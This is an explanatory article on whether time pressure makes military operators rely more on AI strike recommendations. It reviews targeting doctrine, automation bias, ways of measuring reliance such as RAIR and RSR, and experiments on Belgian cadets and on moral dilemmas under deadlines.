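# Time pressure and reliance on AI advice in military moral decisions

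## The question and where it comes from

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify possible targets and recommend whether to strike them. A person then approves or refuses the strike, often with little time to decide. Psychologists and military ethicists want to know how time pressure affects this decision. It may make people more likely to follow the system's advice, even when the advice is wrong. Such mistakes are more serious in moral decisions because they harm other people.

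A drone operator is looking at a group of enemy fighters. The screen shows how important the position is, how likely a strike is to kill civilians and roughly how many, what it may do to buildings that civilians depend on, and the chance that allied soldiers will die. Some of those soldiers may die if the operator holds fire. The AI system then recommends an attack, and the operator has four seconds left to decide. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) put Belgian cadets and officers in roughly this position, with either four or fifteen seconds. An operator with hours to decide could ask where the civilian estimate came from, but one with four seconds can perhaps read the figures before accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

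### What the system does and where a person approves

Such a tool is usually called a decision support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term for computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. In targeting, the tool may detect an object in drone footage, classify it (as a tank, a lorry or a group of armed men, for example), rank it against other possible targets, or recommend a strike.

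These jobs leave different amounts of work to the person. A detection only directs attention, whereas a recommendation already reflects a weighing of the options. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, distinguish information assistance, where the system reports on the presence of enemies and the risk to allies, from decision assistance, where it recommends the best course of action.

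Errors at the early stages carry over into later ones, though. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Current versions are presumably better. But an officer who approves a strike on "a tank" is relying on the software's label, whether or not any system recommended the strike.

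As for the approval itself, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the pursuit of a newly discovered target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain:

- **Find:** sensors pick up a possible target.
- **Fix:** staff confirm what it is and where it is.
- **Track:** sensors stay on it.
- **Target:** staff choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval to engage.
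- **Engage:** someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the operator.
- **Assess:** staff look at what the strike did.

The restrictions in the "target" step include the expected damage to civilians, the rules of engagement, the law of war and a list of places that nobody may strike. Strikes planned well ahead go through more checks. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, candidate targets go on a list, and a validation board chaired by the commander or a delegate decides which are valid. The commander then approves a prioritised selection, and an officer with engagement authority approves the engagement.

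"A human approves the strike" can describe quite different situations, from a board with a legal adviser and a folder of intelligence to something close to one operator and one screen. The Air Force notes that when an armed drone finds the target itself, the first two steps can happen almost at once, and the "target" and "engage" steps may not need lengthy coordination or approval. The drone experiments imitate this shorter process.

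### Why time is short

Some targets move. The Air Force's example is an enemy leader leaving a compound. Staff estimate a "window of vulnerability" for such a target. An operator who hesitates until it closes loses the opportunity, which matters, but doing nothing remains available as a default and leaves things much as they were.

Doing nothing is a worse default when the target threatens one's own side. The Air Force's example is enemy troops flanking friendly forces, whose soldiers are in danger for as long as staff spend checking. NATO accepts in advance that commanders may have to take more risk to engage time-sensitive targets.

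The remaining source of pressure is the queue. AI systems can produce recommendations faster than people can review them, so time runs short even if no single target is urgent. According to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the US military used AI to help deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours in the 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people work in parallel, so this is not the time anyone spent on a target, but it gives an idea of the load. A reviewer could spend an hour on one case, but the others would have to wait. Just Security asks whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations on compressed timelines can exercise independent judgment at all.

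This difference matters for interpreting the evidence because experiments usually reproduce only the fleeting target, by putting a countdown on a single case. The Belgian scenarios mention danger to allied troops, but delay harms nobody in them. When a participant ran out of time, the next scenario began. A finding from such a task applies fairly well to the leader leaving the compound, but less well to an officer in the eighth hour of a queue, for whom tiredness and a long run of correct recommendations may matter more than a time limit. The time allowed also differs, since in Air Force doctrine a team may have to complete targeting in minutes, while the Belgian experiment gave one person seconds.

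Some of the urgency may also come from vocabulary. Air Force doctrine warns that staff apply the term "time-sensitive target" to high-priority targets that don't need to be struck quickly, such as an enemy headquarters, and that this confusion can lead to worse decisions about whether to strike.

### What makes the choice a moral one

Most of the moral judgment in a strike decision involves two principles of the law of armed conflict, distinction and proportionality. Distinction allows an attacker to target fighters and military objects, but never civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, even when the target is lawful, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and hold back if the harm would be excessive.

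Under NATO's rule for facilities with both military and civilian uses, a commander applies the distinction test first and only then the proportionality test. If a power station supplies a barracks and a hospital, for example, the commander must first decide whether it is a valid military objective. NATO asks commanders to make this judgment in good faith, using the information available at the time. When time is shorter, a commander can find out less independently, so a larger share of that information comes from the AI system.

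Distinction often depends on a fact, such as whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher or a school bus, that someone can usually establish later. Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit, so two competent officers with identical information may reach different conclusions. Refusing to strike does not necessarily resolve the problem either. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, the experimenters told cadets that leaving an enemy alone would result in five allied deaths.

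### Advice, reliance and bias

AI advice here means a recommendation or label from a computer system that a person may accept or reject. Examples are the word "attack" on a drone operator's screen and a box captioned "rocket launcher" around a lorry.

Reliance means letting the advice settle one's decision, and it shows in what people do rather than in what they say about trust. An operator who was about to hold fire but fires after the system advises "attack" has relied on it. An operator who would have fired anyway has only agreed with it, although the two cases look the same to an observer.

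Relying on AI advice is often sensible, but *overreliance* is a problem. It means following wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it. For example, an operator who would have recognised the irrigation pipes on the lorry instead accepts the caption and approves the strike. *Underreliance* means rejecting right advice when one's own decision is wrong. Measures that reduce one error can increase the other. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje reports an experiment on judging faces with AI help. Overreliance fell when the advice was delayed and shown only selectively, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

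Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other information. For example, operators of Lavender, a targeting system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions, according to Just Security's summary of the reporting. The bias is a way of deciding, and overreliance is one possible result. It is hard to notice because it does no visible damage while the system is right.

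The terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" are awkward for moral choices because both presuppose a right answer. The lorry case has one, but a close proportionality judgment may not. If it doesn't, a researcher can show that the advice changed the decision, but not that it changed it for the worse. For this reason, the Belgian experimenters mixed moral trials, in which values conflict, with clear trials, in which the right answer is obvious.

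### The worry and its opposite

Much of the proposed regulation of military AI relies on human oversight. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons and require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Just Security reviewed a set of Senate bills from the same year and found that most treat human judgment as the primary safeguard. These bills do not specify how much time an operator needs for that safeguard to work.

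The worry is that human checks on AI advice fail when time is short. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), automation bias is particularly acute under high pressure, when people have limited time to assess or cross-check a system's output. Someone may then launch an attack based on that output without assessing whether the attack is lawful, "essentially acting as a human rubber stamp". Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that time pressure, cognitive limits and the opacity of the systems together leave people with only a marginal role, even where a person formally keeps the authority. Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, argues that decision support speeds up operations and also risks weakening moral agency through automation bias. If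 both effects are real, the system helps create the conditions in which people rely on it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

This account of what hurried people do is plausible but could be wrong, because reading and considering advice also takes time. An operator with four seconds may decide from the risk figures without taking in the recommendation, or may rely on training and a general distrust of machines. Samotin (2026), of the United States Military Academy, discusses automation bias alongside "algorithm aversion", the premature distrust of automated outputs, and notes that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI remains limited.

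Ignoring the AI's advice can also be dangerous. If the system recommends holding fire because it has detected civilians, an operator who dismisses the advice may kill them. Time pressure may also make people worse at the task in general without changing how much the advice influences them. This would look much like overreliance if researchers only counted errors, because hurried people would approve more bad strikes in both cases.

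If haste makes people defer to AI advice, a longer minimum review time should help. If people defer just as much when they have plenty of time, extra seconds will help little, and the remedy has to be a change in how the system presents its advice or whether it gives any.

Only one line of experiments varies both the deadline and the presence of AI advice in moral decisions. This is the Belgian work in Salatino and colleagues' 2025 paper and in *Split-Second Decisions*. Other studies examine either deadlines on tasks such as luggage screening or lethal choices with no deadline, as in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The remaining evidence is the record of real operations, where deadlines, advice and moral stakes occur together but nobody varies them one at a time.

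## How experiments measure reliance on advice

An operator who agrees with advice may not have relied on it, so a researcher has to find out what the operator would have decided without it. The researcher can ask for an answer before showing the advice, or have people decide similar cases without advice and use those decisions as a baseline.

### One answer or two

In a two-stage design, the participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. The design comes from research on human advisers, and most studies in the field now use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used it. The design is useful because it can reveal reliance in a single trial. If a participant first chooses to hold fire, then attacks after the AI recommends it, the advice is the most likely reason,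 although a second look at the case may also have changed the participant's mind.

In a one-stage design, participants see the advice before they give any answer. Strike approval usually works this way, and so does the Belgian task, in which Salatino and colleagues showed the recommendation after participants had reviewed the scenario but before they chose. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell from a single trial whether the advice changed the participant's choice. They have to compare trials with and without advice, which gives only the net effect. For example, if wrong advice caused 15 in 100 participants to err and prompted two others to avoid an error they would otherwise have made, researchers would see a net increase of only 13 errors.

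The formats also change how people behave. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) used both formats in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, and they cite earlier findings that people overrely less when they have to answer before seeing the advice. Experts who have already worked out an answer may also pay less attention to later advice, even if it is good. So a low reversal rate in a two-stage experiment doesn't establish that the same people would resist a recommendation shown from the start. If there is a deadline, the experimenter also has to decide whether it limits the first answer, the second, or both.

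### Counting agreement and changes of mind

The two simplest measures are these:

Agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Reversal rate = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ all cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed

Agreement is weak evidence of reliance. If an AI system and a person are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time even if the person never looks at the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also notes that cases where the two agree from the start do not clearly signal reliance. The reversal rate avoids this problem by leaving those cases out, but it does not distinguish people who dropped a mistake from people who dropped a right answer.

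Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that keeps them apart. When the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right, four things can happen:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
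| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people's own mistakes that they correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their own right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong:

RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + underreliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

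RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice would score 1 on each. Neither score is very informative without the other, because someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes an answer has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers picked so that the AI was wrong on half, although it was right 86% of the time in general. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a general tendency to keep their own answers seems to explain it at least as well. These participants switched to the AI's answer in 30%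 of the cases where switching was right and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong, so they hardly told good advice from bad.

Researchers calculate overreliance in different ways, so published figures may not be comparable. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even when the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases, because it matters ethically whether the advice led someone into an error. The denominators also vary. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, the person is right and the advice wrong in 20, and the person switches to the advised answer in 10 of those. Overreliance is 50% when calculated as 1 − RSR (relative self-reliance), which divides by the 20 cases, but 10% under Raees and Papangelis's formula, which divides by all 100.

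RAIR is hard to measure in clear strike trials because almost everyone is right the first time, leaving hardly any mistakes for good advice to correct. Researchers can use such trials to study overreliance, but they learn very little about underreliance from them.

### Separating haste from reliance

Without a first answer, the usual measure is a difference between error rates:

Effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

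In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) compared how well participants in an air traffic control task detected conflicts between aircraft with and without a decision aid. Participants made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without it, and were more accurate than without it when it was right.

To find out whether a deadline increases reliance, the researcher needs this difference twice, once under each deadline, and then has to subtract again:

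Effect of the deadline on reliance = (errors with wrong advice − errors with no advice, short deadline) − (errors with wrong advice − errors with no advice, long deadline)

If the result isn't zero, statisticians speak of an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor (the advice) depends on the level of another (the deadline). The following error rates are invented:

| | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
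|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10% | 22% |
| Wrong advice | 25% | 37% |
| Difference | 15 points | 15 points |

Researchers cannot tell from trials with wrong advice alone whether time pressure increases reliance, because hurried people also make more errors without advice. The four-second deadline raises errors from 25% to 37% with wrong advice, and from 10% to 22% without advice. Wrong advice adds 15 points under either deadline, so the difference of differences is zero, and reliance has not increased. If errors with wrong advice had reached 47% at four seconds, the advice would have added 25 points there, a 10-point increase in reliance.

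This calculation also depends on the choice of scale. The advice misled 15 people in 100 under both time limits. As a share of those who would have been right alone, that is 17% with fifteen seconds (15 of 90) and 19% with four seconds (15 of 78). On this second scale, which is closer to 1 − RSR, reliance rose slightly under the shorter limit. A small interaction can therefore appear or vanish depending on the scale, so only a fairly large one should be persuasive.

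A difference of differences is also harder to estimate precisely than a simple difference, because it combines four error rates, each with its own random error. If the four rates come from separate groups of equal size and vary to a similar degree, each group needs about twice as many people to match the precision of a simple difference. The Belgian experiments reduce this problem by putting every participant through every condition. Still, an experiment with a few dozen people may miss a moderate interaction. The Belgian team designed *Split-Second Decisions* to measure a difference of differences, and made some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong for that purpose.

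### When the AI recommends both attack and restraint

Strike experiments often report the percentage of trials in which participants attacked, but this percentage can stay the same even when participants rely heavily on advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cadets working alone attack in 60% of moral trials. An AI system then recommends attack in half the trials and restraint in the other half. The cadets attack in 90% of the trials where it recommends attack and in 30% of those where it recommends restraint. They still attack in 60% of trials overall, although the advice has moved them by 30 percentage points in each direction.

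In their 2025 experiment, Salatino and colleagues measured the percentage of decisions to attack and compared it across trial types, across deadlines, and with and without AI. Because they did not separate trials by what the AI had recommended, the percentage could stay the same across conditions whether cadets ignored the AI or followed it closely.

Analyzing clear trials separately helps only a little if most of the advice in them is right. For example, a study might include 15 trials in which attacking is plainly correct and participants working alone attack 95% of the time. The AI gives wrong advice in three of these trials. Participants attack in 97% of the trials with right advice but in only 65% of those with wrong advice. The average over all 15 falls by about four points, which is easy to overlook, even though wrong advice has raised the error rate from 5% to 35%.

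A better measure takes account of the direction of the advice:

Movement towards the advice = attack rate when the AI recommends attack − attack rate when it recommends restraint

In the example with the 60% average, the gap is 60 points. The gap measures reliance only if the same scenarios, or properly matched ones, appear with both recommendations. Otherwise, it would be large even if nobody read the advice, because any sensible system recommends attack mostly where people would attack anyway.

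### Choices without an agreed answer

RAIR, RSR and error rates require a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly studied these measures on classification tasks with a fixed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that moral advice may not have one.

The Belgian team used two groups of five officers to choose its scenarios, according to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*. The first group rated 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target and the risks to civilians, civilian infrastructure and allied troops. They judged 55 to be morally demanding and 30 to be morally unchallenging, of which 15 were clear cases for attack and 15 were clear cases against. The second group then said whether they would attack in each of the 55 demanding situations, and the team kept 15 in which at least one officer would.

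These officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the team treats as a sign that they hesitated and so that the decisions were difficult. But if the figure refers to the 15 scenarios that the team kept, a fairly solid majority of four officers out of five would have held fire in each one. That majority still doesn't establish the right answer, since the law leaves the judgment to the commander and the dissenting officer may have had good reasons.

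Experiments can still measure how far people move towards the advice. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice based on moral rules, such as the rule against killing, made people more likely to follow those rules, but advice to choose whatever does the most good overall had little effect. An experiment with only one kind of advice would have shown either a clear influence or almost none, so researchers should test both kinds and report the results separately.

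Clear trials have correct answers, but the moral question in them is easy. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* partly avoids this problem by using random advice. Random advice carries no information, so following it cannot improve decisions on average. But participants did not know the advice was random, so listening to it may have been reasonable from their point of view.

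### Trust, confidence, responsibility and the sense of control

Many experiments also collect ratings, which are easier to obtain than evidence of reliance. In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." But people can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but takes the advice anyway because it is the best option available. People can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice.

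People's ratings of their reliance and trust are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how much they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. In the hotel-review experiment, adding explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

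A change in confidence, meaning how sure people are of their own decision, doesn't necessarily show reliance. Confidence can rise when the AI agrees with someone who had already decided, and fall when the AI disagrees with someone who then sticks to the original answer. In both cases the advice has affected the person, which may be worth knowing, but this isn't reliance because the decision didn't change.

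The Belgian team also asks participants how responsible they feel for each decision, on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). These ratings cannot replace a record of what participants decided. An officer might feel less responsible because a machine was involved, even if he decided exactly as he would have alone, while another might follow the machine blindly and report full responsibility because of his military training. Felt responsibility is still worth measuring, since people who feel less responsible may take less care in future.

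Because people may give answers that make them look good, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* by Salatino and colleagues adds an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. Participants estimate the time between pressing a key and seeing the result. People tend to perceive the gap between their own action and its outcome as shorter than it is, an effect called temporal binding. The researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency.

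Other psychologists doubt that interpretation. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (2014) cites studies that found temporal binding when people merely watched someone else act. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites evidence that the effect depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) adds that where intention made a difference, the difference was rather small.

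Indirect measures of agency and self-reports of responsibility can give different results. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the indirect measure indicated more agency in moral trials, while cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI system. Even a perfect measure of agency would not show whether someone relied on advice, because a person who accepts a bad recommendation and presses the key still causes the strike and may feel that they caused it.

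### Missed deadlines

Some participants run out of time, especially when they have only four seconds to decide. In the Belgian task, the next scenario then began, leaving no decision to score. Researchers often drop such trials and calculate percentages from the rest. This can bias the percentages, because the missing trials probably aren't a random selection.

Loft found that participants responded more slowly when they were right despite wrong advice than in matched cases without an aid. Overruling the aid apparently takes extra time. If so, a short deadline cuts off some people who were about to reject bad advice, while everyone who accepts it at once finishes in time.

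Excluding trials in which participants run out of time can distort the measured rate of reliance. In a hypothetical experiment, the AI wrongly recommends an attack in 100 trials under each of two deadlines. With the long deadline, participants follow the advice in 20 trials and reject it in 80, a rate of 20%. With the short deadline, they follow it in 20 and reject it in 60. In the other 20, they are still checking when time runs out and would have rejected the advice. If the researcher excludes those 20 trials, the rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25%, even though participants are no more inclined to follow the advice. Exclusion could also make reliance look lower than it is, for instance if the people who time out are mainly those who stop to read the advice and would have been persuaded by it.

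Counting a missed trial as a decision to hold fire is realistic, because an operator in the field who doesn't answer usually doesn't fire. But this method makes a slow participant appear to have followed the advice when the AI recommended restraint and to have rejected it when the AI recommended attack.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, avoided losing data by letting the timer run into negative numbers. Participants who took longer than 30 seconds forfeited a bonus but could still answer, and the researchers measured RAIR and RSR from the answers. This deadline is less strict than the one a drone operator faces when a target disappears. If a study needs a hard cut-off, researchers can report how many trials people missed in each condition and calculate the results twice, counting the missed trials first as following the advice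 and then as rejecting it. Salatino and colleagues (2025) do not report how many trials participants missed.

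## Why a deadline might raise or lower reliance

An operator with less time does less before deciding. This raises reliance on AI advice if the operator skips checking it, and lowers reliance if the operator skips reading it. At least six mechanisms are plausible. Several can operate at once, and they lead to different predictions for the same experiment.

### Why hurried people might check less

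A deadline might raise reliance because operators have limited attention. An operator who watches a drone feed, answers the radio and reviews recommendations can't do all three properly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found that complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking the advice is then the easiest task to drop, because the system is usually right and skipping the check has no visible effect.

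If attention is the main mechanism, a deadline should increase reliance most in people who have other work to do, such as an officer with a queue of targets. A participant with one scenario on one screen has less competing work, so an experiment of that kind that found no effect of the deadline would be only weak evidence against the attention account.

Another explanation distinguishes fast from slow thinking. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes Type 1 processes as quick, effortless and unconscious, and Type 2 processes as slower, effortful and conscious. A deadline leaves less time for Type 2 processes, but the person still needs an answer and can take the one on the screen, "attack". Relying on the advice in this way is close to the definition of automation bias, and it is probably what most people have in mind when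 they warn about people rubber-stamping AI advice.

In the fast-thinking account, unlike the attention account, the operator may have nothing else to do and may even have read the risk figures, but doesn't weigh them. Taking other tasks away wouldn't help much in that case, though withholding the recommendation until the operator has formed a view might.

We can't tell from a theory of fast thinking which shortcut people will take. A hurried cadet could go by the AI's recommendation, the largest number on the screen, a habit from training or a gut feeling. A deadline raises reliance on the AI only if its advice is the easiest of these to use.

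### When skipping the check is reasonable

Both accounts treat a missing check as a lapse, although it may be a sensible choice. Checking takes time, during which the target may move or allied soldiers may come under fire. On a cost-benefit view, a person checks only if the expected loss that the check avoids is greater than the cost of checking:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and C is the downside of checking. A shorter deadline mainly lowers q, since people catch fewer mistakes when they check quickly. It can also raise C if checking risks missing the deadline.

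As an invented example, suppose the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, and a person loses 100 points for acting on wrong advice and 3 points for each check.

| | 15-second check | 4-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice that the check catches (q) | 80% | 20% |
| Expected loss avoided (p × q × L) | 8 points | 2 points |
| Cost of checking (C) | 3 points | 3 points |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

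With four seconds, the check isn't worth making, but the operator can still choose between following the advice unchecked and deciding alone. If hurried operators working alone get 22% of cases wrong and lose 100 points for each error, they lose 22 points per case on average. They would lose only 10 by following the advice unchecked, so doing that is reasonable, though it will still produce some overreliance. If the advice were wrong in 30% of cases, they would lose 30 points by following it and would do better alone.

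Dividing C by q × L gives the error rate above which a check becomes worthwhile, which is 3.75% for the 15-second check and 15% for the 4-second check. A deadline should therefore change behaviour only when people believe the error rate lies between those two figures. If they think it is lower, they won't check even with fifteen seconds, and if they think it is higher, they will check (or ignore the advice) even with four. An experimenter could test this by varying the AI's accuracy. The attention and fast-thinking accounts would be harder to test this way because neither is quantitative.

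Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If a wrong strike loses 1,000 points instead of 100, the 4-second check avoids an expected loss of 20 points and is easily worth the time. People should therefore check more when civilians may die than when they are looking for knives in luggage. But the delay may also do more harm if allied soldiers are in danger in the meantime.

"Reasonable" here means only that skipping the check lowers the expected loss, given beliefs about the system that may be badly mistaken. The ICRC objects to rubber stamps because nobody has judged whether the attack is lawful, and that remains a problem even if the error rate is low. A close proportionality case may have no right answer, so it is unclear what p refers to there. The inequality also leaves out the right advice that people reject after a hasty check. Including it would make the 4-second check look even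 worse.

### Felt responsibility

The loss in the inequality affects behaviour only as much as the operator feels it. Someone who regards the strike as the system's decision, or the commander's, may give the loss less weight. An operator who counts only a third of it values the 15-second check at about 2.7 points instead of 8, which is less than the 3 points lost by checking. This operator would skip the check even with plenty of time. Johnson's concern that decision support weakens moral agency is related, and the Belgian team's responsibility ratings are also relevant.

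The added effect of a deadline is less obvious. A deadline may give people an excuse ("there was no time"), so that they feel less responsible and rely on the AI more as time gets shorter. But working with an AI system may reduce how responsible people feel by the same amount under every deadline. They would then check its advice less however much time they had, and the deadline would have no effect on reliance.

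Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If participants rate their responsibility after they decide, they may rate it low because they followed the advice. To test this, researchers would have to change how responsible participants feel beforehand, for example by telling some that they will have to justify their decisions to a superior, and then record who checks the advice.

### Why hurried people might use the advice less

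A deadline might lower reliance because reading and understanding a recommendation also takes time. Rehren notes that time pressure may often reduce comprehension instead of suppressing Type 2 thinking. The remark concerns moral dilemmas without an adviser, but it applies naturally to advice. Someone who has formed an impression of the scenario but runs out of time to take in the recommendation will go with that impression, so decisions made with AI will look like decisions made without it.

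Whether a deadline raises or lowers reliance probably depends on how the screen presents the advice. The word "Attack" takes a fraction of a second to read, an estimate of civilian deaths takes longer, and a paragraph of explanation takes longer still. Under a deadline, operators should be less likely to take in advice that is long or arrives late, which could protect them if the advice is bad. If the advice is a single word, they may read it but miss the risk figures, which could leave them more exposed to bad advice.

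Firm moral rules could also limit the influence of advice. An officer who believes in never firing on civilians can apply that rule quickly, so neither a deadline nor a recommendation to attack should affect the decision much. This would fit Wolff's finding that only advice based on moral rules had much effect.

A rule protects civilians only if the operator knows that they are civilians. An operator who would never knowingly fire on civilians may still fire on their lorry full of irrigation pipes if the software has labelled it a rocket launcher. Firm rules should therefore help against a bad recommendation but not against a bad label. They also offer little guidance on proportionality, which is a matter of degree.

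### What deadlines do to moral choices without AI

These accounts depend partly on what hurried people do without advice. The best-known theory of this is the dual-process account of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues developed from the early 2000s. It concerns sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person saves several. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man.

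Greene's explanation is that the thought of pushing someone sets off a strong Type 1 reaction, which slow reasoning about costs and benefits rarely overrides, while the thought of using the switch sets off a weak reaction or none. Researchers call the choice that saves more people *utilitarian*, and the refusal to do harm in order to save them *deontological*. If the theory is right, a deadline should make people less utilitarian. In decisions about strikes, this would suggest that hurried operators become more reluctant to accept civilian deaths for a military gain, which is not what most critics of fast targeting expect.

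The evidence for this prediction is weak. Rehren pooled 68 studies with about 14,000 participants. Experimenters limited or extended people's time, gave them a second task, tired them out, or encouraged them to think in a particular way. Judgments were 0.06 standard deviations more utilitarian when people had more scope for reflection, a very small difference that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. None of the four methods, including time limits, had a significant effect by itself. There were also signs that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, and one standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

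A defender of the theory could reply that many of the experiments failed to change how people think. This objection has some support, since the studies that verified their manipulation showed a slightly larger effect, 0.11, that did differ from zero. Rehren answers that if the manipulations in the other studies failed, those studies are uninformative and can't support the theory either.

An average effect near zero could also result from real effects in opposite directions cancelling out. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites studies in which time pressure lowered utilitarian judgments, raised them or left them unchanged, and others in which the effect depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500. A large study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), did not support the theory's prediction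 that time pressure lowers utilitarian judgments. It compared 543 people under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the other group 45.3%, a difference that was not significant and ran in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection, in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), is that researchers infer how people reasoned from their answers. Researchers count anyone who diverts the trolley as having reasoned about consequences, and anyone who doesn't as having followed a moral rule. This works only if people use just these two kinds of reasoning, each kind always leads to its own answer, and nobody makes mistakes. An even split between the two answers could come from people choosing at random.

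This objection matters for studies of deadlines because haste probably makes some answers random. Suppose that 80% of unhurried people would divert the trolley in one dilemma and 20% would push the man in another, and that a deadline turns 30% of answers into coin tosses. Diverting falls to 71% and pushing rises to 29%. A researcher might conclude that time pressure makes people less utilitarian in the first dilemma and more so in the second, although nobody's moral views have changed. In a strike experiment, random answers would similarly lower a high attack rate and raise a low one.

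### Dilemmas with eight seconds or no limit

Rehren's analysis covers judgments about what one should do and leaves out studies that asked people what they *would* do, a question closer to an operator's situation. Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, asked Italian university students what they would do in 60 sacrificial dilemmas, half resembling the switch case and half the footbridge case. The students read each scenario at their own pace. When the proposed action appeared, 25 students had eight seconds to read it and answer yes or no, and 28 had no time limit.

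| | Eight seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian choices, switch type | 71% | 68% |
| Utilitarian choices, footbridge type | 22% | 22% |
| Average response time, switch type | 5.7 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Average response time, footbridge type | 4.9 seconds | 8.8 seconds |

The deadline nearly halved the time students took but hardly changed their choices. They answered the footbridge dilemmas faster than the switch dilemmas and mostly refused, with or without the deadline. This fits the idea that people apply a firm rule against using someone in this way, but the students may have answered quickly because they found the case easy for some other reason.

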